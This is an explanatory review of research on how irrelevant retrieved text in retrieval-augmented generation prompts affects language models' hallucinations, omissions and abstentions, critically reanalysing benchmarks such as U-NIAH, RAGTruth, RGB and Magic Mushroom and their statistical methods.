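# Hallucination under noisy retrieved context: how the share of irrelevant text in a prompt raises the risk of unsupported answers

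## What counts as noise, and what counts as a hallucinated answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model receives text from a search step along with the question. Without that text, the model relies on its training data, which may be out of date and doesn't include a company's internal files or last week's news. The search step is imperfect, and much of what it returns is irrelevant to the question. Researchers call this irrelevant text "noise". Noise can raise the risk of hallucination, which is an answer, or part of one, that the supplied text does not support.

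Before anyone asks a question, software cuts the documents into chunks, typically of a few hundred tokens each (a token is a word or a fragment of one). The chunks often overlap so that a sentence on a boundary appears whole in at least one of them. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a list of numbers, with similar lists for passages with similar meanings. When a question arrives, the same model converts it too, and the system scores every chunk by how close its numbers are to the question's. It keeps the k best-scoring chunks, a setting known as top-k. Some systems add a reranker, a second model that rescores these chunks against the question. The system then pastes the chunks into a prompt with the question and some instructions, and the language model writes its answer.

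In *U-NIAH*, Xiong, Gao and colleagues (2025) planted facts about an invented school of magic in long documents, which they split into 600-token chunks that overlapped by 100 tokens. They retrieved 5 chunks when the answer needed three facts, 10 when it needed seven and 20 when it needed fifteen. They deliberately retrieved more chunks than facts because a search that returned exactly three chunks for three facts would have to rank them perfectly.

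Top-k retrieval returns k chunks even when fewer than k useful chunks exist. Its similarity score is also a poor measure of usefulness. *LLM-Oriented Information Retrieval* (2026) attributes part of the noise to vague or ambiguous questions and part to embedding search, which tends to fetch passages that are on topic but lack the needed fact. Keyword search, by contrast, misses shades of meaning.

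### Measuring the share of noise

The noise share, which papers usually call the noise ratio, is the fraction of chunks in the prompt that contain none of the needed information. If three of five chunks are relevant, the noise share is 2/5, or 40%. If the search step returns 107 chunks and only the same three are relevant, the noise share is 104/107, or 97%. At 600 tokens a chunk, the prompt also grows from about 3,000 tokens to about 64,000.

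The noise share rises more slowly as the number of chunks grows. Going from 5 chunks to 10 raises it from 40% to 70%, but going from 107 to 214 raises it only from 97.2% to 98.6%, even though that adds another 64,000 tokens. Xiong and colleagues place one of their error thresholds at 97%, where a difference of one percentage point either way can mean dozens of chunks.

The measure also does not count irrelevant text inside a relevant chunk. The shorter planted facts in that experiment took up 50 to 100 tokens, so a 600-token chunk that counts as relevant may be at least five-sixths filler. A prompt can therefore have a noise share of zero and still consist mostly of irrelevant text.

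Similar-sounding ratios sometimes measure something else. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) vary the "distractor proportion", the share of the filler made up of distractors, from 0 to 100%. Their longest prompts run to 128,000 tokens, split into passages of 100 to 150 tokens, only one of which contains the answer. In these prompts, varying the distractor proportion changes the kind of noise, but the noise share as defined above stays over 99%.

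### Four outcomes from one prompt

Suppose a trader asks what to bring to register for a stall at Marlow Street market, and the search step returns five chunks. One lists photo identification and proof of address. Another, from a later notice, adds a certificate of liability insurance. A third gives the rules for the food market on Quay Road, where traders must show a hygiene certificate. The last two concern parking and a summer concert. The noise share is 60%, and the model might produce any of these:

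| Outcome | The model's answer |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | Photo identification, proof of address and an insurance certificate |
| Omission | Photo identification and proof of address |
| Hallucination | Photo identification, proof of address, an insurance certificate and a hygiene certificate |
| Abstention | The documents do not list the requirements |

Because of the omission, the trader arrives at the desk without insurance. Because of the hallucination, the trader pays for an inspection that nobody at Marlow Street asks for. After the abstention, the trader only has to make a phone call. Abstaining is a mistake in this case because the evidence is in the prompt. If the search step had missed both registration chunks, abstaining would have been right, and any list of papers would have been a fabrication.

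A model may also leave out the insurance and add the hygiene certificate in the same sentence. Xiong and colleagues count such answers separately from those with only missing or only invented items. They also have a category for what they call self-doubt. For example, when asked about a pizza, one model named all three planted ingredients but then said they were a mistake because pizza makers do not typically use them.

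Most studies don't count omissions, hallucinations and abstentions separately. *MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 270 questions about long documents, tells the model to reply "Not answerable" when the documents lack the answer, but its automatic grader marks every refusal as incorrect. A fall in accuracy could therefore come from omissions, hallucinations or abstentions. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separates abstentions from hallucinations but has no class for omissions, so an incomplete list has to be put in another class.

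A hallucination rate is misleading without the rate of correct answers. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) points out that a model that refuses every question earns a perfect score for faithfulness to the documents. When the researchers told ChatGPT-5-mini not to make things up, its faithfulness became nearly perfect in the same conditions where it failed to extract the facts at all.

### True statements can still be unsupported

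Suppose the model also tells the trader that a passport counts as photo identification. This is very likely true, but it counts as a hallucination because none of the five chunks contains it.

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) counts details that the references don't support as hallucinations even when they are true, which may seem harsh. It does so because models err fairly often when they supply detailed facts, partly because their stored knowledge goes stale, and because RAG applications usually instruct models to avoid facts the references don't support. The rule also has a practical basis, since users cannot tell a correct addition from an incorrect one without looking it up, which retrieval was supposed to make unnecessary.

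*RAGTruth* is a collection of 17,790 responses from six 2023 models, including GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2. The models answered questions from three passages, described businesses from structured data, or summarized news. Two annotators independently marked each stretch of text that the source did not support. Their agreement was 91.8% at the level of whole responses and 78.8% at the level of individual stretches. They sorted the unsupported text into conflicts, which contradict the source, and baseless information, which the source does not contain. It is a conflict if a model writes that a restaurant takes reservations when the data lists it as not taking them. If a model mentions "takeout and delivery options" when the data confirms takeout but doesn't mention delivery, the claim about delivery is baseless.

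Both conflicts and baseless information can be subtle. In one conflict, a review complained that a restaurant was always crowded, and a model wrote that the restaurant was in a crowded area. In a case of baseless information, a model described a recipe's onions as cooked. Niu and colleagues found baseless information much more common than conflict, especially in question answering. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) keeps this division under older names, with "intrinsic" for content that is inconsistent with the context and "extrinsic" for content that nobody could verify from it.

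The question-answering responses contained at least one hallucination in 29.1% of cases, and the count ranged from 48 of 989 for GPT-4 to 510 of 989 for the smallest Llama 2. These models have long been superseded, so the rates are out of date. But each prompt held only three passages and included an instruction to reply with a set sentence if they lacked the answer, so a model evidently doesn't need much noise to hallucinate. The annotators also tagged additions that might be true as hallucinations. These made up 13.5% of all hallucinated spans and about 29% of those in question answering, so the choice of definition substantially affects how much hallucination is counted.

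Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) formalize that choice in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. Under reference faithfulness, an answer is a hallucination if it contains any claim that the reference does not support. Under factual correctness, it is a hallucination only if it contains a claim that the reference contradicts, or a specific claim that is false. A correct answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference is therefore a hallucination only under reference faithfulness. The researchers compared automatic graders with human judgments of factual correctness on 900 answers to general-knowledge questions. For most pairings of grader and answering model, changing the grader's instructions from faithfulness to correctness brought its judgments of the same answers closer to the human judgments. The researchers accept that faithfulness is often the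 intended target for RAG.

Not all studies of RAG use a strict test of support, which counts an answer as hallucinated if the retrieved text doesn't support it. Joren and colleagues found that leading models answered correctly 35 to 62% of the time when the retrieved text lacked the information for a definite answer. Some of those answers came from memory, and some were presumably good guesses at yes-or-no questions. The study counted them as correct, but many would be hallucinations under a strict test of support.

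### Unrelated text, distractors and false statements

The concert notice in the Marlow Street prompt is unrelated text, which is noise on a different subject from the question. The Quay Road rules are a distractor (also called a "hard negative" in some papers), which resembles the question or the answer but doesn't support a correct answer. A false statement supplies a wrong answer to the user's question. An example would be a chunk stating that Marlow Street requires a fire certificate instead of insurance. *NOVA* (2026) makes the same distinctions and divides distractors into passages about the people or things in the question, passages that describe the same relationship between other parties, and passages on the general theme.

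Researchers make each kind of text differently. For unrelated text, *Injecting External Knowledge into the Reasoning Process Enhances Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) pairs each question with three random passages from the whole collection. Gao and colleagues do something similar and also use filler that repeats a few words about green grass and blue sky. For distractors, they take keyword-search results from Wikipedia and use a language model to remove any that contain the answer. Without that check, a stray answer in a "noise" passage would make noise look helpful. To make a false passage, researchers usually take a correct one and replace a key name with another of the same type.

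False statements in the retrieved text make hallucination harder to define. If a model repeats the false statement about the fire certificate, its answer is wrong, but the supplied text supports it. A grader that checks only for support would pass the answer, while one that compares it with a reference answer would fail it.

Papers also use the same labels differently. Joren and colleagues complain that "relevant" can mean anything from containing the answer to sharing a topic with the question, and "irrelevant" is no more precise. The random documents in Luo and colleagues' benchmark are distractors taken from other questions, so a few may happen to be related to the question being asked.

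### What else changes when the noise share rises

The obvious way to raise the noise share is to raise k, the number of retrieved passages, but this also lengthens the prompt, and length may do harm by itself. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy still fell when they replaced the filler with blank space, and when they hid it from the model entirely but kept the evidence at its original distance from the question. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes that length itself is the cause, having found that small models look up a fact just as well amid thousands of tokens of neutral text. Both would agree that adding ordinary passages cannot settle the question because, as Liu notes, length never increases without something else changing too.

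Adding chunks also changes where the evidence sits in the prompt. If the system lists chunks from best to worst, each extra chunk goes between the evidence and the question. This matters because models tend to use the middle of a long prompt less reliably than its ends, a pattern that Xiong and colleagues saw again in their tests.

A wider search may also find evidence that a narrow one missed. In the same experiments, retrieval was 99% complete for three facts but only 80% complete for fifteen, and most of the failures occurred at the narrow top-k setting. Widening the search could therefore improve the answer even as it raises the noise share. By contrast, replacing relevant chunks with noise in a prompt of fixed size removes evidence as the noise share rises. At 100% noise, the prompt contains no evidence, so the experiment tests whether the model abstains.

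As more chunks are retrieved, the kind of noise also changes, because search ranks chunks by similarity to the query. The first irrelevant chunks tend to be close distractors, and later ones are less related. The noise share also depends on how many facts a question needs. If questions needing 3, 7 and 15 facts get 5, 10 and 20 chunks, with each fact in a separate chunk, the noise share starts at 40%, 30% and 25%, so the hardest question has the smallest share of noise.

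Experimenters have handled these problems in different ways. *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (2026), for instance, keeps the number of passages fixed and replaces the top-ranked distractors with lower-ranked passages from the same collection.

| Study | What the researchers vary | What they hold fixed | What else moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | How far down the ranking the search goes | The questions and planted facts | Length, position, kind of noise, sometimes whether all the facts are present |
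| Gao and colleagues | Distractors as a proportion of the filler | Total length, presence of the answer | Little else; the noise share itself hardly changes |
| Luo and colleagues | Related or random documents, two or four of them | The source document; approximate length for a given number | Length, between two documents and four |
| *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* | How strongly the other passages compete | Number of passages, the answer passage, nearly all of the length | Little else |
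| Liu | Neutral text or statements that imitate the evidence | Length and position of the evidence | Contradictory statements multiply in longer prompts |
| Du and colleagues | Amount of filler, including blank or hidden filler | The evidence and the question | In most tests, the distance between them |

Removing noise raises the same difficulty in reverse, because a filter that lowers the share of noise also shortens the prompt. Gao and colleagues therefore ran one series that removed distractors, another that removed random passages at the same rate, and a third that shortened the prompt without changing the mix of relevant and irrelevant text.

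Holding the length constant doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the filler itself can affect the score. Liu found that a small Qwen model scored 59.1% on a multiple-choice exam with no filler, 57.5% when the prompts were padded to 4,096 tokens with neutral text, and 36.0% when the padding was blank space.

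## The Starlight Academy experiment: errors as the noise share rises

*U-NIAH* raised the noise share by retrieving more and more of a long document. It counted the facts that models left out separately from the items that they invented, and both became more common as the share rose. It reported that the proportion of missed facts was 33.53% higher above a noise share of 44%. Above 97%, in very long prompts, the probability of inventing an item was 355.82% higher. But these thresholds are based on only three questions, and only one of them would normally produce a noise share above 97%.

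### How the experiment worked

Tests of this kind hide facts ("needles") in a long text (the "haystack") and ask a question that requires them. To stop the tested models from answering from memory, the researchers used several language models to write about an invented world. The world centers on Starlight Academy, a school of magic with its own history, campus, courses and sibling school.

One question is which courses first-year students must take. Fifteen sentences each name one course, such as Levitation Fundamentals, and the surrounding text also mentions courses for older students. Another question is about the seven colors of a magical rainbow. Seven sentences describe them as ingredients, such as emerald liquid and golden mist. The last question is about pizza, not the school, and needs three facts. The study also had questions with longer facts of 400 to 500 tokens, and some of these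 questions called for explanations, but the noise analysis left out all the questions with longer facts.

The documents ranged from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens. The researchers placed the first fact at a chosen depth and spread the rest evenly over the remaining text. For example, if the first of three facts was 10% of the way through, the others were at 40% and 70%. They repeated this with the first fact at 20%, 30% and so on up to 100%, where all the facts appeared together just before the question.

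The search step then passed 600-token chunks to the model in one of three settings:

- **Top-k:** 5, 10 or 20 chunks for 3, 7 or 15 facts.
- **Half-full:** the best-ranked chunks, until they filled half the context length under test.
- **Full:** the best-ranked chunks, until they filled all of it.

At 128,000 tokens, the half-full setting holds about 107 chunks and the full setting about 213. The full setting therefore gives the model nearly the whole document, with the chunks reordered by similarity to the question.

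The noise analysis covered four models: Llama 3.1-8B, Llama 3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B. The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The researchers also ran the tests with the chunks in reverse order, which mostly lowered the scores. If they ran every combination, they collected 720 answers at each context length, but all to the same three questions.

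Another language model graded each answer 1, 3, 5, 7 or 10. Answers with minor omissions got a 7 and answers with inaccuracies got a 5, so the score combines all types of error.

The study first compared top-k retrieval with giving the model the whole document, using ten models and with the longer facts included. Retrieval averaged 9.04 and the whole document 8.67. Retrieval matched or beat the whole document in 82.58% of trials.

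### More text did not always mean a lower score

The table gives the four models' average scores for the shortest and longest documents.

| Question | Document length in tokens | Top-k | Half-full | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza, 3 facts | up to 16,000 | 9.95 | 9.23 | 9.67 |
| Pizza, 3 facts | 64,000 to 128,000 | 9.49 | 7.93 | 8.39 |
| Rainbow, 7 facts | up to 16,000 | 9.43 | 8.56 | 8.67 |
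| Rainbow, 7 facts | 64,000 to 128,000 | 7.20 | 8.06 | 7.07 |
| Courses, 15 facts | up to 16,000 | 8.40 | 7.61 | 7.23 |
| Courses, 15 facts | 64,000 to 128,000 | 6.71 | 6.86 | 5.25 |

On the courses question, the full setting had the lowest score at every length, as expected if noise does harm. But on both the rainbow and the courses questions, half-full beat top-k once documents passed 16,000 tokens, even though its prompts contained far more noise. U-NIAH attributes this to the wider search, which found facts that top-k had missed. In the worst case, with fifteen facts in a document of 127,000 tokens, the search found only 40% of them.

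Missing evidence also helps explain why top-k scores fall as documents grow. Prompt length can't be the cause, because a top-k prompt for the courses question holds about 12,000 tokens whether the document has 20,000 or 128,000. In a longer document, the search has more chances to miss a fact and more close distractors to return instead.

The published pizza scores are harder to explain because they contradict a simple rule that more noise means worse answers. The models scored lower with half-full prompts than with full ones in all four length bands, even though the full prompts were twice as long and had a higher noise share. The gap was widest between 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, at 7.96 for half-full prompts against 9.42 for full ones. Missing evidence can't account for the gap, since the search found all three facts in nearly every trial. The paper doesn't comment on this result. Swapping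 the two columns for this question would restore the expected order, but nothing in the paper suggests that they were switched by mistake.

### Omissions and inventions when all the facts were present

The researchers excluded trials in which the search had missed a fact, then sorted the remaining errors to see what models get wrong when the search finds every fact. On the courses question, 86.9% of the errors were omissions alone. On the pizza question, 51% of the errors involved hallucination: 35.1% only added invented items, and 15.9% also left something out.

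These are shares of the wrong answers, not of all answers. They don't show that models hallucinated more often about pizza than about courses, because the pizza question produced fewer errors.

The length of the list could account for much of the difference. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of missing each fact and adds an invented item to 6% of its answers, whatever the question. With three facts, it leaves something out of about 6% of its answers, so roughly half of its wrong answers include an invented item. With fifteen facts, it leaves something out of about 26%, and around 80% of its wrong answers contain only omissions. These hypothetical figures come close to the published pattern without any change in the model's tendency to hallucinate.

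U-NIAH offers another explanation, that models fall back on background knowledge when a prompt holds little key information and a lot of noise. That may be true, but the pizza question is a poor test of it. The question, taken from Gola (2024), *Multi Needle in a Haystack*, a test published by the software company LangChain, asks for the secret ingredients of the perfect pizza. The planted answer is figs, prosciutto and goat cheese, but any model could name many other toppings. The question also doesn't say how many ingredients there are, whereas the rainbow question asks for seven colors. So the highest reported share of hallucinations comes from the one question in the noise analysis where the invented world doesn't keep models from drawing on prior knowledge.

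Gola also tried a version with ten ingredients. In one run with a 24,800-token context, GPT-4 named only the last four in the text and invented none. One run is weak evidence, but it fits the pattern that errors on long lists are mostly omissions.

The count of invented items probably includes two kinds of mistakes. A model might make up a course that appears nowhere in the document, or it might list a real second-year course as a first-year one. Both are hallucinations, but the second comes from a distractor in the prompt that a better filter could remove.

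Self-doubt, where a model finds the facts but then doubts them, was less common. It reached 11.30% among the smaller models when documents exceeded 16,000 tokens and the chunks were in reverse order. At least one of the published examples is debatable. A model listed all seven rainbow colors but began by saying that the text did not explicitly mention the colors of the magical rainbow. That remark was accurate, because the planted sentences describe a magical rainbow *potion* and the question was about a magical rainbow.

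### How large the increases were

Both threshold figures are relative increases. A rise of 355.82% means that models were about 4.6 times as likely to invent an item above the threshold as below it. The rate could have risen from 1% of answers to 4.6%, for example, or from 10% to 46%. The starting rate can't have been above 22%, because the rate above the threshold would then exceed 100%.

The paper plots the error rates but doesn't state them, and the researchers have not revised it since posting it in March 2025. Without those rates, readers can't tell which threshold matters more. For example, a 33.53% increase in missed facts would add about five percentage points to a rate of 15%, while a 355.82% increase would add less than four points to a rate of 1%.

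### How a regression tree finds a threshold

The researchers found both cut-offs with a regression tree, a method that sorts data into groups by simple rules such as "noise share above 44%", using a program from the software library scikit-learn. According to scikit-learn's guide *Decision Trees*, the program by default tries every midpoint between neighboring values in the data as a possible cut-off. It keeps the one that gives the smallest sum of squared differences between individual results and the average error rate on their side of the cut-off. It can then split each side again, which may be how the researchers arrived at a condition that combines a long prompt with a noise share above 97%.

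This procedure finds a cut-off whether or not anything changes abruptly there. Suppose the share of facts that models miss rises in a straight line, from 2% at a noise share of 20% to 4% at 40%, 6% at 60% and 8% at 80%. The program compares cut-offs at 30%, 50% and 70% and chooses 50%, because its average squared distance is 1 and the others' is 2. The average miss rate is 3% below that point and 7% above it, so someone could truthfully report that missed facts rise by 133% when the noise share exceeds 50%. A reader might conclude that a noise share of 45% is safe and 55% is not, though the miss rates at those two shares differ by only one percentage point.

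The cut-off also depends on which noise shares the experiment included. The scikit-learn guide warns that small variations in the data can produce a completely different tree. It recommends limiting the tree's depth or setting a minimum group size to avoid fitting chance patterns, but the U-NIAH paper reports neither setting.

After finding the cut-offs, the researchers checked that the groups on either side differed significantly. They mention no separate data for this check, and testing a cut-off on the same data used to choose it makes the result look stronger than it is. Medical statisticians have known about this problem for decades. Altman (1998), in *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints*, criticized cancer researchers for trying every possible cut-off for a tumor marker and reporting the one with the lowest P value (the probability of seeing at least as large a difference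 by chance if the marker had no effect). This method gives a false positive about 40% of the time instead of the intended 5%. In one breast cancer study, correcting for the search raised a P value from 0.0224 to 0.29, which is no longer significant. Gregory and Burchill (2013), in *A new approach to dealing with the analysis of cutpoints*, add that choosing the most significant cut-off exaggerates the size of the effect as well as its significance.

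The 40% figure doesn't apply directly here, because a regression tree minimizes squared distances rather than P values, and the U-NIAH data contain many more observations than a typical marker study. The method is also unlikely to have produced the general rise in errors, since U-NIAH reports that both omissions and hallucinations increase overall with the noise share, with a steeper increase in omissions for the smaller models. The exact positions of the thresholds and the sizes of the jumps are much less certain.

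### What the 44% threshold separates

When the search finds every fact, the top-k noise shares of 40%, 30% and 25% are all below the 44% threshold, while half-full and full prompts from long documents are well above it. The threshold therefore roughly separates top-k from the other two settings. This is deduced from the chunk counts, and the paper doesn't discuss it.

The noise share exceeds 44% in some top-k prompts, mainly when the search misses relevant facts. If it finds two of the three pizza facts, three of the five chunks are noise, so the noise share is 60%. If it finds five of the seven rainbow facts, the share is 50%. In these trials, the model leaves facts out because the prompt doesn't contain them. The search missed part of the evidence in 10.18% of all trials, mostly in the top-k setting. The researchers excluded such trials when they sorted the errors, but they don't say whether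 they also excluded them when they looked for thresholds. If they didn't, part of the 33.53% increase reflects missing evidence rather than distraction by noise.

### What it takes to pass 97%

If r of n chunks are relevant, the noise share exceeds 97% only when n is greater than r/0.03. The next table applies this to the three questions, with each fact in its own chunk.

| Relevant chunks | Chunks needed to pass 97% | Approximate prompt length in tokens | Noise share at 128,000 tokens |
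|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | more than 100 | 60,000 | 98.6% |
| 7 | more than 233 | 140,000 | 96.7% |
| 15 | more than 500 | 300,000 | 93.0% |

The longest context in the experiment was 128,000 tokens, so the noise share for the rainbow and courses questions could exceed 97% only if several facts shared a chunk or the search missed some of them. Facts did share chunks when the researchers placed them all at the end of the document, since seven facts of 50 to 100 tokens fit into one to three chunks. In long documents, the other nine placements kept the facts far enough apart to fall into separate chunks.

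So most of the prompts above 97% must have been long prompts about pizza, though this too is a deduction, since the paper doesn't break the result down by question. The prompts below 97% included the other two questions at almost every length, along with the shorter pizza prompts. The two groups therefore differed in noise share, prompt length and mix of questions. If models tend to add toppings they know from elsewhere, invented items would be more common above 97% even if the noise share had no effect of its own.

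The 97% threshold also matters little for systems that retrieve only a few chunks. If one chunk is relevant, the noise share doesn't pass 97% until the system retrieves 34 chunks, or about 20,000 tokens. With ten chunks, the share is at most 90% unless none of them is relevant.

Another experiment changed the kind of noise. The researchers hid the fifteen course names inside longer passages, which chunking was bound to split. They surrounded these passages with either unrelated essays by Paul Graham or related text, including descriptions of courses for older students and courses at the sibling school. Retrieval did at least as well as reading the whole document in 74.7% of trials with the essays and 65% with the related text. The researchers conclude that related text interferes more with retrieval, but this measure also depends on how well the models read the whole document. With the longest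 documents, GPT-4o-mini using retrieval scored 7.8 among the essays and 9.6 among the related text, which is the opposite of what their conclusion suggests. These scores cover all errors, so they don't show how many answers contained hallucinations.

Length is also a possible cause of the errors above 97%, but the evidence conflicts. When Du and colleagues added 30,000 tokens of blank space to prompts, accuracy fell by up to 20% for a small Llama 3 model and 17% for a small Mistral model. On one of the tasks, however, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 made no mistakes at any length. In a retrieval test by Liu, 32,000 tokens of visible neutral text did not lower accuracy, but hiding the same text from the model lowered it by 46 points. Liu attributes this drop to the long gaps that hidden text leaves between positions, which models never encounter in training. Both studies measured accuracy rather than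 hallucination, and their prompts were about half as long as the 60,000 tokens at which the pizza question passes 97%.

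## Raising the noise share while the number of passages stays fixed

U-NIAH raised the noise share by retrieving more text, so its prompts also grew longer. Other researchers keep the number of passages constant and replace useful passages with irrelevant ones. In a prompt of five passages, each swap raises the noise share by 20 percentage points and barely changes the length. Accuracy usually falls with more swaps, but some of the drop comes from losing useful passages rather than from the added noise.

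### The RGB benchmark

Chen, Lin and colleagues introduced an early test of this kind, RGB, in *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024). They used ChatGPT to write questions about recent news, which models could not easily answer from memory, and kept 300 in English and 300 in Chinese. For each question they searched the web, cut the pages into chunks of up to 300 tokens, and sorted the best-matching chunks by whether they contained the answer. They defined noisy documents to include only distractors, such as reports about the 2021 Nobel Prize in Literature when the question is about the 2022 prize.

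Each prompt held five documents, zero to four of them noisy. An answer counted as correct if it contained the expected words, so the scores combine all types of error. ChatGPT, the best of the six 2023 models tested, scored 96.3% on the English questions with no noise, then 94.7%, 94.0%, 90.0% and 76.0% as the noise share rose to 80% in steps of 20 points. For these simple questions, the researchers found a statistically significant decline only at 80% noise.

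The loss of useful documents could produce this curve by itself, though the curve looks like a threshold at which noise overwhelms the model. Suppose noise has no effect, and a model needs only one useful document to answer correctly but fails to use each one 25% of the time, independently of the others. It would answer correctly 99.9% of the time with five useful documents, 99.6% with four, 98.4% with three, 93.8% with two and 75% with one. ChatGPT's scores have much the same shape.

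Noise did cause some of the errors. One model gave the name of Apple's headset as "Apple Reality Pro", a prediction from a noisy document, although another document gave the real name, Vision Pro. When asked for Tesla's revenue in the first quarter of 2022, it gave only the revenue from cars. Both answers are hallucinations, but the researchers don't report how common such cases were.

In a separate test, every document was noise, and the researchers told the models to reply with a set sentence if the documents lacked the information. The best refusal rate was 45% on the English questions and 43.3% on the Chinese questions, even counting refusals that were worded differently. One model, asked which country won the most medals at the 2022 Winter Olympics, named Germany, using figures from the 2018 games.

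Later results on this point conflict. In *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph*, Amamou, Gagnon and colleagues (2026) ran the same test with GPT-4o-mini, which refused fewer than half of the questions in every setup. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) used different questions and required three small models to state either "answer" or "abstain". The models answered at most 3% of the questions when given five distractors and told to abstain if the evidence was insufficient.

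### Thirteen models on the RGB questions

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Caldas and de Souza (2025) gave 300 RGB questions to 13 models. Nine were generative models, which write their own answers, and four were extractive models, which can only copy a span of the supplied text. They shuffled the documents, repeated each test five times with different random selections, and limited the context to 1,500 tokens, or about five of RGB's longest chunks. They prompted the models to answer based on the context and didn't mention declining to answer.

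The table shows average accuracy, calculated from the scores that the two papers give for each model. It counts all errors.

| Noise share | Chen and colleagues, 6 models (English) | Caldas and de Souza, 4 extractive | Caldas and de Souza, 9 generative | Caldas and de Souza, all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.1% | 80.7% | 93.3% | 89.4% |
| 20% | 88.5% | 72.2% | 86.2% | 81.9% |
| 40% | 87.1% | 63.5% | 80.9% | 75.5% |
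| 60% | 82.2% | 56.1% | 75.1% | 69.2% |
| 80% | 67.1% | 46.4% | 68.4% | 61.6% |

Average accuracy across the 13 models fell by six to eight points at every step, with no threshold. Some models declined less evenly. Phi-3 Mini lost 13.5 points at the first step, while Llama 3 8B had its largest drop between 40% and 60% noise. Over the whole range, GPT-4o lost 14 points and GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 43.

The noise share alone doesn't determine how much accuracy falls. The same questions and noise shares produced a bend in one study and a nearly straight line in the other. The ChatGPT model in the original test was also GPT-3.5 Turbo, yet it scored 76.0% at a noise share of 80%, against 45.6% here. The results for GPT-4o-mini also differ. Amamou and colleagues saw no decline as noise increased, while Caldas and de Souza saw a fall from 96.5% to 77.8%. The prompt may be one reason, since RGB's includes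 a warning that the documents may contain noise and theirs doesn't. The token limit may also have cut off useful text in some prompts, and newer models may have seen the 2022 and 2023 news stories in training.

The researchers also measured F1, the word overlap between an answer and the expected one. The extractive models scored higher at low noise because they copy short phrases, while generative models write longer answers. But the extractive models' F1 fell faster as noise increased.

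Two more scores came from RAGAS, a toolkit that uses a language model as a grader. "Response relevancy" measures whether an answer addresses the question, and "faithfulness" measures whether the context supports it. Faithfulness fell along with accuracy, but not in proportion. For the extractive models, it dropped from about 0.80 to 0.50, close to their fall in accuracy. For Llama 3 8B, it dropped only from about 0.55 to 0.40, while accuracy fell from 93% to 61%. Relevancy didn't always fall. It stayed near 0.80 for the extractive models even as their accuracy nearly halved, so their wrong answers were still on topic.

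These faithfulness scores measure how well a model's answers agree with GPT-4o's, not how often the model hallucinates. The researchers used GPT-4o's answers as the reference because RGB provides only the key words of each answer, and GPT-4o-mini made the comparisons. At a noise share of 80%, GPT-4o itself was wrong 18.5% of the time. An answer could also score lower for including a detail that the documents supported but GPT-4o had left out. That may be why Llama 3 8B scored only about 0.55 with no noise, even though 93% of its answers were correct. The decline in scores is consistent with more hallucination under noise, but the size of the increase can't be estimated from it.

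### Replacing chunks at random

In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Muthyam (2026) retrieved two or five chunks for each of 500 reading-comprehension questions. Each chunk then had a 10%, 20% or 30% chance of being replaced by a random one from the whole collection, so most replacements would have been unrelated text. The answering model was FLAN-T5-base, which is small and old by current standards.

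The probabilities are not noise shares. If one of five retrieved chunks contains the answer, the noise share is already 80% before any replacement.

The share of answers that exactly matched the expected one was 42.1% when each chunk had a 10% chance of being replaced, 37.3% at 20% and 33.9% at 30%. Muthyam describes this decline as gradual rather than abrupt, but the design more or less guarantees that, because a chunk with the answer survives replacement 90%, 80% or 70% of the time. If the search had found the right source paragraph for 80% of the questions, 72%, 64% and 56% of the prompts would still contain text from it. The actual figures were 71.1%, 63.9% and 56.1%.

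The answer appeared in 67.2%, 60.4% and 54.1% of the prompts. Dividing the exact-match scores by these figures gives 63%, 62% and 63%, so the model did about equally well at all three levels after accounting for missing answers. Lost evidence explains nearly all of the decline, and the additional unrelated text did no measurable harm.

By contrast, retrieving five chunks instead of three, with none replaced, raised the share of prompts containing the answer from 74.9% to 79.6%, but exact matches fell from 48.1% to 36.7%. The model's 512-token input limit may explain some of this drop, since the five-chunk prompts came close to it on average.

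### Ten passages with several kinds of noise

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Magic Mushroom*, built a benchmark that lets researchers choose the mix of noise. Each prompt in the main experiment contained ten passages, and the noise came in four kinds:

- **"Distracting"** passages are rewritten copies of a useful passage with the key fact changed. These are false statements, not distractors in the sense used so far.
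- **"Low quality"** passages are on the topic but contain errors, little information or broken formatting.
- **"Inconsequential"** passages are accurate and on the topic but don't help with the answer.
- **"Irrelevant"** passages come from other questions.

The researchers drew these at random in a ratio of about 10:7:7:7, so roughly a third of the noise was false statements. They told the models to say they could not answer if the information was insufficient. GPT-4 graded the answers for correctness and gave partial credit for incomplete ones. The next table averages the published results of ten models on 1,584 questions that each need a single fact.

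| Noise share | Correctness | Abstentions | Correctness lost to wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 79.1% | 9.7% | 1.5 points |
| 10% | 77.8% | 9.5% | 1.8 points |
| 30% | 76.0% | 8.8% | 2.0 points |
| 50% | 72.9% | 9.3% | 2.6 points |
| 70% | 62.6% | 12.3% | 4.4 points |
| 90% | 45.7% | 18.2% | 7.0 points |
| 100% | 17.3% | 27.2% | 15.6 points |

Zhang and colleagues call the last column the hallucination rate, but it covers only questions that a model had answered correctly without any retrieved text. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, scored 36.8% from memory. With ten noise passages, it lost 23.4 points to wrong answers and 0.8 to abstentions, and gained 5.5 on other questions, which left it at about 18%. If a model doesn't know an answer and copies a false one from a passage, the column doesn't count the error, so wrong answers were much more common than it suggests. At a noise share of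 100%, correct answers and abstentions together account for less than half of the total.

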